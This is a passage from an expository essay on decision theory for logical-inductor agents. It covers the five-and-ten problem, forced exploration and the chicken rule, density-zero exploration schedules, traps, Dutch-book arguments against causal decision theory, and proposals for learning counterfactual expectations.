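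"If the agent takes the ten, its utility is 1" has a short proof. Once the deductive process has revealed it, the last term must be exactly zero, and the conditional probability of utility 1 given the ten is 100 per cent, however unlikely the ten is. For example, if the price of "the agent takes the ten" is a millionth of a dollar, the price of "the agent takes the ten and its utility is 1" must also be a millionth, and no amount of money can push it down to a hundredth of that. If the price of the ten is zero, the convention for conditioning on such sentences also gives 100 per cent. Since the agent breaks ties in favour of the ten, it takes the ten either way.

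An ordinary logical inductor respects the equation only in the limit, so the ratio can stay wrong forever.

Eisenstat says the research is meant for decision problems in which the agent can't prove what an action leads to, at least with its computing power, and must generalise from experience instead. The five-and-ten game only illustrates the difficulty, and in that game the proof is easy. He would like more ideas to carry over from agents with oracles, but he thinks learning from experience is a different kind of problem and will need new ideas.

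His fix doesn't cover the case where the ten is replaced with a machine that pays 1 whenever the agent uses it, but whose program is too complicated for anyone to analyse before the agent has to choose. A person would try the machine a few times and conclude that it pays. The agent has no theorem linking the machine to the payoff, so it can price "the agent uses the machine" at a millionth of a dollar and "the agent uses the machine and its utility is 1" at a hundredth of that. These prices are consistent with propositional logic, and the rich trader can keep them there, so the agent takes the five every day.

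### Does the agent simply prefer the five?

A bolder defence denies that the agent has made a mistake. On this view, an agent that always takes the five has a strong preference for the five, and a utility function that ranks the ten higher describes the agent badly. The preference comes from the order and budgets of the traders, which you can change if you want an agent that takes the ten.

The reading is part of a wider attempt to explain goals without utility functions. *A case for LLMs as self predictors*, a forum post on language models written under the mentorship of the AI researcher Richard Ngo, treats a goal as something an agent expects to happen and that depends on its own actions. For example, "I will be hydrated" is a goal if the agent expects to make it true by drinking a glass of water. The post treats long-term goals as biases, meaning beliefs so firm that other beliefs adjust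 to fit them. Most Olympic medallists probably didn't expect a medal when they were young, but they had some drive that shaped what they believed about diet and training. In a logical inductor, unequal budgets could create such biases by giving some traders more influence than others, though the post acknowledges that traders don't yet provide a fully satisfying explanation of these biases.

Saying that the stuck agent "likes fives" predicts its behaviour perfectly, but the supposed preference disappears as soon as the agent learns something. In the example with the $10,000 trader, one accidental choice of the ten would wipe out the trader's money. The price of the ten would then rise, and the agent would take it from then on. Similarly, someone who avoids a restaurant because of a false rumour about food poisoning doesn't dislike the food, and you can find this out by telling them the truth.

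The agent's code also contains a utility function, and the agent takes the five because it wrongly estimates the value that function assigns to the ten. An agent that preferred the five could take it even with a correct estimate.

A defender can reply that preferences are only a tool for predicting what an agent does, so its behaviour is the only evidence of what it prefers. But then no consistent behaviour can count as a mistake. If the five were worth a hundredth of the ten, an agent that kept taking the five would merely count as preferring it even more strongly. The claim that good beliefs lead to good decisions becomes true by definition, and it doesn't help anyone build an agent that gets the ten. Changing the order of the traders does work in this game, but it requires knowing which bill is better, because otherwise we can't tell which traders to favour.

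### How often would an inductor get stuck?

The worst-case objection is harder to dismiss. Garrabrant's example needs a trader that starts out very rich, and neither he nor Eisenstat estimates how often an inductor would get stuck without such a trader.

In the simple market with the $10,000 trader, large mistakes are also harder to sustain than small ones. If the ten is worth 1 and the other bill is worth v, the traders who are wrong about the ten must hold more than a fraction 1 − v of the money to keep the agent away from it. When v is 0.9, they need only a little over 10 per cent, but the agent then loses 0.1 a day.

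That is somewhat reassuring for a choice between two bills. An agent with hundreds of options has many more chances to undervalue a good one, and its errors don't cancel out. If it overvalues an option, it tries it and the traders who were wrong lose money, but it may never try an option it undervalues, and so never discover the mistake.

A trader needn't start out rich, either. It could make money by predicting something else well, such as arithmetic, and then use that money to hold down the price of an action. If the agent never takes the action, the trader loses nothing. Eisenstat gives a similar reason for taking hostile traders seriously. He mentions the "malignancy of the universal prior", the worry that a predictor built by weighing all possible programs will give influence to some that predict well only in order to gain it. But a trader with no hostile intent would do just as much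 harm if it were excellent at arithmetic and had a mistaken rule about unusual actions.

It's also hard to say what a typical inductor is, because the definition doesn't specify how common different inductors are. The 2016 algorithm produces a particular sequence only after someone has chosen an order for the traders, and it is far too slow to run under many orders and count how often the agent gets stuck. One could prove a result for some natural order, such as shorter programs first. Until somebody does, it remains possible that most inductors would take the ten.

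## The view that the agent must be made to try every action

The agent's designer need not wait for such a proof, because forced exploration works even against a trader that starts out rich. Garrabrant adds it to the five-and-ten agent by putting two clauses in front of the comparison. Choose a small threshold ε, say 0.01. On day n the agent goes down this list and follows the first line that applies:

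1. If P_n(A_n = 5) < ε, take the five.
2. If P_n(A_n = 10) < ε, take the ten.
3. If E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10), take the five.
4. Otherwise, take the ten.

The first two lines are the chicken rule, with prices in place of proofs.

### Why the agent can't foresee its own trials

The agent has no coin to toss, and everything it does follows from the day's prices. Its trials are unpredictable all the same. To see why, take a sentence S_n that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below ε:

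S_n ↔ P_n(S_n) < ε.

Suppose ε is 0.01. If the price stayed at half a cent, S_n would be true every day, and a trader could buy a share every day and gain 99.5 cents on each. If the price stayed at two cents, S_n would be false every day, and a trader could sell a share every day and gain two cents on each. A logical inductor's prices can't be exploited in either way, so the price converges to one cent, just as it converged to 80 cents for the sentences with that threshold. S_n is then true on about one day in a hundred, and no efficient method can pick out those days.

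A designer can use S_n as a trigger. Whenever S_n is true, the agent takes the action it least expects to take on a trial day. If the agent has k actions, it then takes each one on at least a fraction ε/k of days in the long run.

Garrabrant's version does not need a separate sentence, because "the agent takes the ten" behaves just like S_n. As long as the conditional expectation is higher for taking the five, the agent takes the ten exactly when the price of that sentence is below ε. In a 2020 talk, *What Would I Do? Self-prediction in Simple Algorithms*, Garrabrant presents this as a general way for a program to make its own randomness, by predicting what it will do and then doing the opposite.

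### How the trials ruin the rich trader

In the earlier example, a trader with $10,000 held down the price of the contract on the ten against other traders with $100 between them. The agent prefers the five when that price is below 50 cents, and to keep it there the rich trader must stake slightly more than the others do. On most days the bets still lapse, but on a trial day the agent takes the ten and the others' contracts pay a dollar each. Even if the rich trader stakes as little as it can, the others then double their money at its expense.

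| Trial | Rich trader's stake | Rich trader's money afterwards | Others' money afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $9,900 | $200 |
| 2 | $200 | $9,700 | $400 |
| 3 | $400 | $9,300 | $800 |
| 4 | $800 | $8,500 | $1,600 |
| 5 | $1,600 | $6,900 | $3,200 |
| 6 | $3,200 | $3,700 | $6,400 |

To hold the price down after the sixth trial, the trader would need $6,400, but it has only $3,700. The price of the contract on the ten rises above 50 cents, and from then on the agent takes the ten by choice. With ε at 0.01, this takes about 600 days. Starting with more money would only delay the rise, since even a million dollars would last for only 13 trials and the trials never stop.

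Once the agent prefers the ten, it takes the five only in trials. Garrabrant showed that the lower density of days on which it takes the five is at most ε. The running share of such days therefore keeps coming back down to ε, or as close to ε as you like, but it may rise well above ε in between because the trials could come in long runs. If the agent learns the result of each day before the next, the firmer calibration theorem applies and the share should settle near ε. With ε at 0.01, the agent would then average 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995 a day, against 0.5 for the agent that never explored.

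### What the trials cost

The agent loses half a unit, once, by trying the five. Suppose a third option is a button that permanently destroys everything the agent values. The inductor's beliefs about what the button does may be exactly right, but the exploration clause doesn't depend on them. When the price of "the agent presses the button" falls below ε, the agent presses it. Abram Demski, Garrabrant's co-author on *Embedded Agency*, objects in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) that an agent made to explore would eventually press a destroy-the-world button. The forum post *Musings on Exploration* gives more examples of actions that nobody should try, such as launching a nuclear arsenal or flying downward when close to the ground.

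If the agent presses the button with probability ε at each decision, independently of its other decisions, the chance that it has pressed the button at least once after n decisions is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

| ε | After 100 decisions | After 10,000 decisions | After 1,000,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | almost certain | almost certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

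Choosing a tiny ε as a precaution also slows down the learning that the trials are for. Suppose the agent chooses every day between the five, the ten and the button, and the rich trader can survive five trials of the ten but not six. The agent tries the ten and the button equally often, so the chance that six trials of the ten come before the first press of the button is (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6 per cent. Changing ε doesn't affect this chance, only how long the trials take.

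Garrabrant acknowledges that taking a bad action with probability ε could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. His result still holds because each day in his game has its own utility, which the agent's actions on earlier days cannot affect. *Musings on Exploration* objects that such a setting cannot represent irreversible harm, and that the real world contains plenty of it.

The same conflict appears in the theory of reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn from rewards as they act. A trap is a set of situations that the agent can never leave. An agent is asymptotically optimal if it eventually acts as well as possible in every environment in a given class. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), shows that if the class contains traps, an agent either gets caught in one or is not asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal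 agent has to test every trap, since any of them might contain high rewards. It can still be asymptotically optimal after getting caught, because all actions inside a trap are equally bad, and so any of them is optimal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) concludes that such agents all end up destroyed or incapacitated.

Another weakness of forced trials is that they show only what happens when the agent takes an action unpredictably, as Demski points out in *Predictable Exploration*. The environment may also punish exploration itself, as it does in a problem called Troll Bridge.

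### Making the trials rarer

If each decision has only short-term effects, the agent can at least make trials less often over time. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017), which writes up an idea of Garrabrant's, looks for a schedule on which the chance of a trial falls to zero but the trials still bankrupt any trader who keeps the estimated value of a good action too low.

A chance of 2⁻ⁿ on day n falls too quickly. The expected number of trials over all time is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1, and a rich enough trader can survive that. A chance of 1/n also fails, even though 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, because the trader can choose its days. If it holds down the ten only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the chances of a trial on those days are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …, which again add up to 1.

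Garrabrant explained after his talk how the trader could avoid trials on those days. A second trader keeps the price of "the agent takes the ten" just above the day's threshold, so the clause never triggers. Buying one worthless share at each of those thresholds costs about a dollar in total. The same method works against any quickly computable schedule that falls to zero, since traders can always pick a sparser set of days.

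The solution is to have a schedule for every set of days that a trader could pick. The agent gives each efficiently computable infinite set of days X a positive weight p(X), with the weights adding up to 1. On the kth day in X, that set contributes p(X)/k to the chance of a trial. For example, let the set of all days have weight 1/2 and the powers of two from 2 upwards have weight 1/4. Day 1,024 is the tenth of those powers, so the chance of a trial is at least

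1/2 × 1/1,024 + 1/4 × 1/10 ≈ 2.5 per cent.

On day 1,025 these two sets together contribute only 0.05 per cent. The expected number of trials on the powers of two is now at least 1/4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, and the expected number is also unlimited on any other set a trader could choose. But the chance of a trial on day n still tends to zero, because each set's contribution shrinks and the weights add up to 1.

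### When the results come late

*A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* (2018) points out a gap in the proof that trials keep happening. The natural argument is that if trials stopped, a trader could sell a share of "the agent explores today" every day and keep the money. If the price on day n were 1/n, the trader's income would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so the trader would exploit the market.

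Now suppose the result of day n becomes known only on day 2ⁿ. By day 1,000 the trader has sold 1,000 shares and knows the outcome of only nine. In the worst plausible world the other 991 shares pay a dollar each, so the trader is nearly $1,000 in debt, and the debt grows without limit. Traders with unlimited possible losses don't count as exploiting the market. If the trader waits for each result before selling again, it sells on days 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on. Its income is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, which never reaches two dollars. With a fixed ε, the trader would earn ε on every sale, so its income would grow without limit however rarely it sold.

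The author later added a note withdrawing the objection when the agent always finds out whether it explored on day n within some delay f(n) that a trader can calculate. In the example, days 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, … form an efficiently computable set, so the schedule over all sets makes the agent explore on the kth of those days with probability at least p/k, where p is the set's weight. A trader that sells only on those days knows each result before the next sale, and its income is at least p × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit. The objection still applies to the plain 1/n schedule, and to cases where no trader can calculate a limit on the delay.

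None of this makes the button any safer. If the agent presses it with probability 1/n on each day from day 2, the chance that it has not done so by day n is

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3) … (1 − 1/n) = 1/n,

which is 0.1 per cent after 1,000 days. *Density Zero Exploration* acknowledges the conflict. An agent must never take an action that destroys all value forever, but the scheme works only if the agent takes every action infinitely often.

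### Learning from trials elsewhere

An agent could also learn from trials it doesn't carry out itself. In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), Garrabrant describes an agent that has a source of randomness and can simulate the worlds in which it came out differently. With probability 1 − ε the agent never explores, and it learns about the ten from the simulated worlds in which it does. It would then press the button in only a fraction ε of possible worlds. Garrabrant sees a problem if the environment can also learn from those other worlds. It might then reward or punish the agent in one world for what it does in another, and the agent couldn't find out which action is best just by comparing worlds.

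A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* suggests that simpler agents could play a similar role. An agent with a brain of size 10^1000 can simulate one of size 10^999 that faces the same two bills, and see what happens when that agent takes the ten. Each agent then has only a small chance of doing something irreversible. The post's author replies that the usual rule would still make the agent explore infinitely often, however much it had learned from others. To avoid this, simulation would have to replace the agent's own trials, which works only for decisions the agent can simulate accurately.

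### Trying only what is worth learning about

People try a new restaurant when they think they might want to go back. An agent that cares about its total reward over time can explore for the same reason. It tries an action when the expected value of what it will learn is greater than the reward it expects to give up by trying it, so it doesn't need a separate rule that makes it explore.

Suppose the five pays 0.5 a day, and a box pays either 1 every day, with probability p, or nothing. There are N days left. If the agent tries the box and it pays, the agent gains 0.5 on each of the N days. If the box is empty, the agent loses 0.5 once and goes back to the five. The expected gain from trying is

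½pN − ½(1 − p),

which is positive when p is greater than 1/(N + 1). On the last day, the agent needs to think the box more likely to pay than not. With 999 days left, a chance of just over one in a thousand is enough.

Now let r be the probability that the box is a trap, after which the agent gets nothing ever again. The expected gain becomes

½pN − ½(1 − p − r) − ½rN.

With 999 days left and a 10 per cent chance that the box pays, the expected gain from opening it is about 39.5 if the chance of a trap is 2 per cent, so the agent should open it. If that chance is 11 per cent, the expected gain is about −5.4, and having more days left makes it even lower. The agent then never opens the box, so it never finds out whether it was right.

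This is the main weakness of exploring for information. If the agent believes in a trap that doesn't exist, nothing corrects the belief, just as nothing corrected the price of the ten. A rich trader only has to switch to betting that taking the ten would ruin all the days to come. The agent then doesn't take it, and the contracts lapse.

The standard model of an ideal learner has the same problem. AIXI is an uncomputable agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the actions with the highest expected total reward. As *Embedded Agency* notes, caring about future reward can lead it to explore. But the weights depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language. *Musings on Exploration* cites a result by Leike and Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, that if the language gives high weight to a world in which any departure from a certain series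 of actions leads to hell, AIXI carries out that series. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) reports more generally that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior can be asymptotically optimal across all computable environments, even in a weak sense that lets it keep exploring forever at a decreasing rate.

An agent can also stop exploring because it is impatient. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* describes a Bayesian agent that values a reward nine tenths as much for each day it is delayed. This agent must explore early in its life. But if it explores on day 100 and gets nothing, it judges further exploration so unlikely to yield a reward that it stops. At that discount the whole future is worth only ten days of reward, so in the box example the agent would explore only if p were above one in eleven.

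Demski prefers this kind of exploration to forced trials, and he lists what a proof that it works would have to assume. The agent must be patient and get enough feedback about its utility. The payoffs probably can't depend on predictions of its choices. Most importantly, the proof needs some assumption about traps. The weak version of the result assumes that the environment has no traps and that the inductor starts out nearly certain of this. The strong version assumes nothing about the agent's initial beliefs, and would show that only a belief in traps can stop it from exploring enough. Demski presents both as open questions. A commenter adds that the absence of traps is clearly sufficient for learning in some settings, such as when time is divided into episodes and nothing carries over from one to the next.

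*Musings on Exploration* treats false beliefs in traps as a fairly minor problem. An agent that knows some physics can learn how dangerous a nuclear arsenal is from small tests in uninhabited places. A false belief does lasting damage only if the agent has no way to check it except by trying the action. Such a belief usually needs an extra law of nature that applies only to that action, which makes it improbable. Before the agent knows much, it can ask a human whenever it suspects a trap.

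A commenter replies that this underestimates the problem. Some hypotheses may predict perfectly until a critical moment and then mislead the agent, so the agent can't detect them from past evidence. Whether something is a trap also depends on whether you treat your uncertainty as chance in the world or as ignorance about it. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 70 per cent and to hell otherwise, while action B leads to each with equal probability. If these chances are part of how the world works, A is the better bet. But if the outcomes are already settled and you don't know what they are, you face a trap, because you can't find out which world you are in without risking hell. The commenter concludes that no design will deal with every trap, and that the realistic aim is an agent that acts as well as possible given our own beliefs.

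### Must a rational agent explore at all?

In the discussion after Garrabrant's talk, Ben Pace asked whether it was awful to need a special rule to make the agent do things it would otherwise never do. Garrabrant agreed that it was, but said the rule was the best available protection against spurious counterfactuals. A commenter defended forced exploration, arguing that you can work out what most untried actions would do if the universe runs on simple rules. If you can't assume that, the commenter said, you have to accept some failures in order to learn.

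*Musings on Exploration* says that a rational agent should have no rule forcing it to try every action. It should try an action only when it believes the action is not an irreversible trap and expects the knowledge to be worth what it gives up to get it. AIXI estimates that it does better than a copy of itself with exploration steps added. An agent that could rewrite its own code would therefore delete such steps as it matured.

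One reply is that algorithms that explore at random exist partly because the ideal policy is too hard to calculate. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. For a finite list of small environments, a computer can do this in polynomial time. The commenter who makes this point believes that calculating the ideal policy takes longer, but isn't certain of the proof. If so, a bounded agent may have a good reason to randomise that an unbounded one would lack. Sampling in this way doesn't protect the agent from traps, because it can still pick a hypothesis that predicts a high reward from the trap.

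Demski doubts that the agent would delete the clause. If it understands why it explores, it can see that without the clause it couldn't judge the actions it doesn't take. The chicken rule for proof-based agents is a clear case, because the agent never has to carry out the rule's threat but can't reason about its alternatives without the rule.

The argument for deletion also depends on the estimates that exploration is meant to correct. While the rich trader still has its money, the agent's prices make the ten look nearly worthless, so trials of it look like a loss. The agent therefore deletes the exploration clause and takes the five forever. Had it waited until the trials had ruined the trader, it could have deleted the clause safely and saved half a unit on each later trial day. Its prices favour deletion in both cases, so the agent can't use them to judge whether it has explored enough.

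## The view that counterfactual expectations need rules of their own

An agent that values each action by its conditional prices has no other estimate to check those prices against. Exploration supplies the missing evidence but doesn't change how the agent values actions. Some writers question that method. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* compares three accounts of how an agent's counterfactual expectation for an action (the payoff it thinks the action would bring) relates to its conditional expectation.

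### Supposing an action and learning it

In what Demski calls the inferential theory, the two expectations are the same. To work out what an action would lead to, the agent temporarily adds "I take this action" to what it knows and sees what follows, as if it had learned this. An agent that uses probabilities conditions on the sentence, and an agent that works by proof adds it as an axiom. Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory, and the simple agent with the two bills follows it.

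The theory is attractive because it needs only a good theory of belief. But it allows spurious proofs, because an agent that can prove it will take the five gets a contradiction when it adds "I take the ten" to its axioms. Demski thinks the theory is probably wrong, mainly because of Troll Bridge, where an agent that reasons this way refuses to cross a bridge it could have crossed safely.

### The permissive theory

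The laws of probability require your probabilities to fit together, so that the chances of rain and no rain add up to one, but they don't tell you how likely rain is. For some time, Eisenstat favoured treating counterfactuals the same way. On this view, there is no correct procedure for working out what an untaken action would have led to, and an agent may believe almost anything about it as long as its beliefs follow a few rules of coherence.

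Demski's version, the permissive theory, adds a new kind of sentence to the agent's language. C(A | B) means "if B were the case, A would be the case", and it obeys the axiom

(C(A | B) and B) → A.

If the agent would get $10 by taking the ten, and it takes the ten, then it gets $10. The agent can therefore refute a false claim about what an action would yield by taking that action.

C(A | B) has its own price, so the agent doesn't have to divide by the price of B. It can value an action it is certain not to take, and it doesn't need a chicken rule. Spurious proofs also no longer determine an action's value. "If the agent takes the ten, it gets $0" is true whenever the agent takes the five, but C(it gets $0 | it takes the ten) doesn't follow from it.

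However, the axiom doesn't make the agent value the ten correctly either. While the agent takes the five, B is false, so the axiom holds whatever the price of C(it gets $10 | it takes the ten) is. A rich trader could keep that price low, as before. The agent would have to try the ten to correct the price, and Demski would have it do so only when it expects the information to be worth the cost.

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows how much the axiom permits. In Demski's version, a small box holds $1. A big box holds $10 if a perfect predictor foresaw that the agent would take only the big box, and is empty otherwise. The agent can take the big box alone or both boxes. Agents who take the big box alone get $10 and agents who take both get $1, so evidential decision theory recommends taking the big box alone. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because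 the choice can't change what is already in the big box and the small box always adds a dollar.

If p is the probability that the agent takes only the big box, a causal theorist has these counterfactual expectations:

- big box alone: 10p
- both boxes: 1 + 10p

An agent with these beliefs takes both boxes, expects about $1 because p is close to zero, and gets $1. Nothing it sees contradicts its belief that taking the big box alone would have been worse, and this belief is rational under the permissive theory.

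### A bookie who buys the bet back

Demski rejects the permissive theory because he thinks a bookie can make money from any agent whose counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. He first gave only a rough sketch of the argument, and *When is CDT Dutch bookable* asks what setting and assumptions would turn that sketch into a general theorem. In 2020 he revised the argument and set out the bets more carefully.

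Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will take only the big box. Its conditional expectation for doing so is $10, but its counterfactual expectation is $10 × 0.1, or $1.

1. Just before the choice, the bookie offers a contract for 20 cents. If the agent takes only the big box, the contract pays whatever is in the box, minus $1. If the agent takes both boxes, it pays nothing.
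2. The agent isn't choosing yet, so it values the contract by its ordinary probabilities, at 10% × ($10 − $1) = 90 cents. It buys.
3. As the agent makes its choice, the bookie offers to buy the contract back for 10 cents. The agent now uses its counterfactual expectations. If it takes only the big box, it expects to find $1, so the contract would pay $1 − $1 = 0. If it takes both, the contract pays nothing. It sells.
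4. The agent has lost 10 cents, whichever boxes it took.

The same method works for taking both boxes, where the counterfactual expectation is $2 and the conditional expectation is $1. In this case, the contract pays $2 minus whatever the agent gets.

The bookie doesn't exploit private knowledge, since it doesn't know what the agent will do and sets the price using only the agent's probability and two expectations. One could object that between the two offers the agent learns which action it is taking. Demski replies that the agent makes no new observation, and that an agent who will sell the contract back whatever it learns shouldn't have bought it. Betting on its own action might also change what the agent does, but the bookie can make the stakes a thousand times smaller.

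The 10 per cent is harder to explain. An agent who thinks both boxes are always worth a dollar more should be nearly certain that it will take both. The most it will pay for the contract is 10p(1 − p) dollars, which is 90 cents when p is 10 per cent, about one cent when p is one in a thousand, and nothing when p is zero. Demski accepts that his argument covers only actions to which the agent gives some probability just before it decides. He replies that a bounded agent usually gives some probability to several actions, because even a logical inductor isn't certain of its own prices and so can't be sure which action will look best.

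That reply doesn't force a logical inductor's two expectations to agree. If the price of "the agent takes only the big box" is 1/n² on day n, the bookie can make at most about $1.06 in total from day 10 on. Logical inductors can lose a bounded amount, so this agent's two expectations can differ forever. The ratio for the ten-dollar bill persisted for the same reason. Demski suggests that a bounded agent might be allowed larger differences for less likely actions. He also conjectures that the difference would disappear if the agent were patient and knew its world had no traps, because it would be worth trying the action to find out which expectation was right.

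The argument also has trouble when the agent might take an action only by accident. For example, an agent might always go left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits and sends it right. Going left is worth 0, going right costs $10, the ray costs another $1,000, and the ray strikes one time in a thousand. The counterfactual expectation for going right is −$10 and the conditional expectation is about −$1,010, so the bookie's contract pays $1,000 if the agent goes right and is worth about a dollar. The agent buys it for 20 cents and, having decided to go left, sells it back for 10 cents. But if the ray strikes before the sale, the agent keeps the contract and collects $1,000. Averaged over all rounds, the agent then gains about 90 cents a round at the bookie's expense.

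A commenter raised the same problem for forced exploration, since the agent sells the contract when it makes its preferred choice and collects on the trials. Demski concedes that such an agent doesn't lose money, but replies that causal decision theory is meant to advise every agent, including those that explore, and would still advise accepting the losing trades. This is an objection to the theory as advice, but it doesn't show that an efficient trader could exploit an exploring agent, so it gives no reason to change the agent's prices.

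### Two boxes and a seller who predicts

An agent can lose money in this way without betting on its own choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a seller who offers two closed boxes at $1 each. The buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted the choice and put $3 in each box that she expected the buyer not to take. Both of them believe her prediction is right 75 per cent of the time. The box the buyer takes contains money only if she was wrong, so he can expect to lose 25 cents:

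0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

A buyer who follows causal decision theory takes a box anyway. The money is already in place, and at least one box must contain some. His probabilities that the first box is full and that the second is full therefore add up to at least 100 per cent, so one of them is at least 50 per cent. He expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box.

The seller can turn this into a certain loss with one more offer. She makes her prediction on Sunday and will sell the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. The buyer forecasts his own purchase as he would any outside event, and he expects to lose 25 cents on average. He pays the 20 cents, though he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that he would pay even if he followed evidential decision theory on Monday, as long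 as he knew he would follow causal decision theory on Tuesday. As in Demski's argument, he values a choice differently beforehand than when he makes it.

The seller only needs to predict the buyer better than chance, which answers a defender of causal decision theory who doubts that anyone could predict the buyer so well. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer then expects to gain at least 5 cents by buying one of them, but loses 5.5 cents on average. If the buyer is a deterministic program, anyone who has its source code can predict it exactly. The buyer could toss a coin, but a seller who sees him do so can empty the boxes.

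Another defence is that people may reasonably change their view from one day to the next. In Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist would pay in advance to commit to taking only the big box, but would take both once the prediction had been made, because the agent can no longer influence it. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the only difference between Monday and Tuesday is that the buyer is now the one choosing.

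Some modified versions of causal decision theory avoid this problem. A buyer who considers several probability distributions, and judges each box by the distribution that is worst for it, declines to buy any box but still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) argues that a risk-averse causal decision theorist can also decline the risky option in a very similar case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells.

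Losing money in one kind of case is also weak evidence against a whole theory. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) describes a series of choices where evidential decision theory predictably does worse than causal decision theory, and says such cases exist for almost any pair of theories.

Demski argues that the causal and conditional expectations should agree, but he leaves open which of them should change, so his argument doesn't favor either theory. In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz discusses philosophers who think that people should not treat their own acts as evidence about the past while deliberating. In Newcomb's problem, this would make the conditional expectations match the causal ones.

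### Equal but computed separately

Eisenstat came to accept the Dutch book argument, and he and Demski now favour a hybrid of the inferential and permissive theories. On this view, counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree in the situations the agent actually meets, but the agent shouldn't compute one from the other.

A bookie can profit only if the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations actually differ, so this agent would be safe. But because its counterfactual expectations have their own source, they don't have to match the conditional ones inside a hypothetical argument, such as "suppose I could prove that this action is bad". Demski expects this to let the agent cross the bridge in the Troll Bridge problem.

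The agent then needs a reason for two figures it computes separately to be equal. Demski wants them to converge as the agent learns, and he uses Newcomb's problem to show that the permissive theory doesn't make them converge.

Suppose most of the money belongs to traders who believe the causal formulas. A smaller trader believes, correctly, that the big box alone brings $10 and both boxes bring $1. When the market can predict the agent's choice, the two sides agree about the payoff of that choice, so the agent learns nothing. When p is 50 per cent, they disagree. The market then values the big box alone at $5 and both boxes at $6, and its price for whichever option the agent chooses will be wrong by $5. The smaller trader buys a contract on the big box alone and sells one on both boxes. The table shows the value of both contracts at the next day's prices.

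| What the agent does | Contract bought at $5 | Contract sold at $6 | Trader's total | Total if the bet on the untaken action lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes only the big box | rises to $10 | rises to $11 | 0 | +$5 |
| Takes both boxes | falls to $0 | falls to $1 | 0 | +$5 |

When the agent takes only the big box and finds $10, the rich traders conclude that it would have got $11 by taking both. Nobody can check this, so the price can stay at $11. The smaller trader wins $5 on the action taken and loses $5 on the other, so it gains nothing from being right. If its bets on the untaken action had lapsed, it would have gained $5 whatever the agent did, and in time it would have taken over the market.

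Demski hasn't proved that no trader could do better, and he lists this as an open question. A commenter suggested that the price of the untaken action might not change, in which case the smaller trader would profit. Demski answered that he had tried to show this and failed. Eisenstat once defended the agent's belief as reasonable, because the agent might think the predictor rewards it for taking the big box only when it does so as an experiment. Demski accepts that an agent with that belief can't learn otherwise, but he doesn't think this justifies a rule that stops every agent from learning in the ordinary version.

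Demski therefore looks for bets that lapse but don't depend on the ratio of prices. An ordinary conditional contract consists of separate shares, so a proof of "if B, then A" can fix its price, as in Eisenstat's remedy for the two bills. Demski imagines a single contract that nobody can split into shares, which pays if A and B are both true and refunds the buyer if B is false. A proof of "if B, then A" would not force its price up. The price would move only when traders won or lost money on days when B happened.

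Philosophers have also rejected the ratio as the definition of conditional probability, but mainly for conditions with probability zero. Demski would reject it even where it is well defined. This proposal would also give up Eisenstat's remedy, though the market might still learn from experience that proofs about an action's payoff are a good guide. The agent would probably still need the chicken rule, because it learns nothing from these contracts about an action it never takes.

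*Counterfactual Induction* also proposes starting from conditional probabilities rather than calculating them as ratios. Traders can cheaply distort such a ratio when the condition is unlikely, and people don't seem to reason by dividing. To judge what a shortage of Estonian lumber would do to the price of pencils, you imagine the shortage and ask what pencils would cost, rather than estimating the chance of a shortage together with a given price and dividing by the chance of the shortage.

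Demski has only sketched his own proposal. He says the problem is mostly settled if the mathematics works out, but that he has not concretely constructed a solution. He, Garrabrant and Eisenstat thought somebody had once worked out a suitable contract for logical inductors, but they couldn't quickly reconstruct it. Readers later asked about progress, and one of them offered a theory of counterfactuals that would match conditional expectations in ordinary cases. That reader had not fully formalised the theory and had no account of how an agent would learn the counterfactuals.

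### Scoring traders on the action taken

Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* gives an explicit algorithm, based on ideas he shares with Garrabrant. "Garrabrant inductor" is another name for a logical inductor. In this algorithm, each trader gives the market a separate set of trades for each action the agent might take.

1. On day n, the market gives every trader a possible action a, and each trader replies with its trades on the assumption that the agent takes a.
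2. From these trades the market computes a full set of prices for a. It does the same for every other action.
3. The agent uses the prices for a to compute the expected utility of a, and takes the action for which this is highest.
4. To set the traders' budgets for later days, the market looks only at the trades they proposed for the actions the agent really took.

In Benson-Tilsen's notation, the expected utility of a is

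Ê_n[a](U_n) = Σ_σ P̂_n[a](σ) · U_n(σ),

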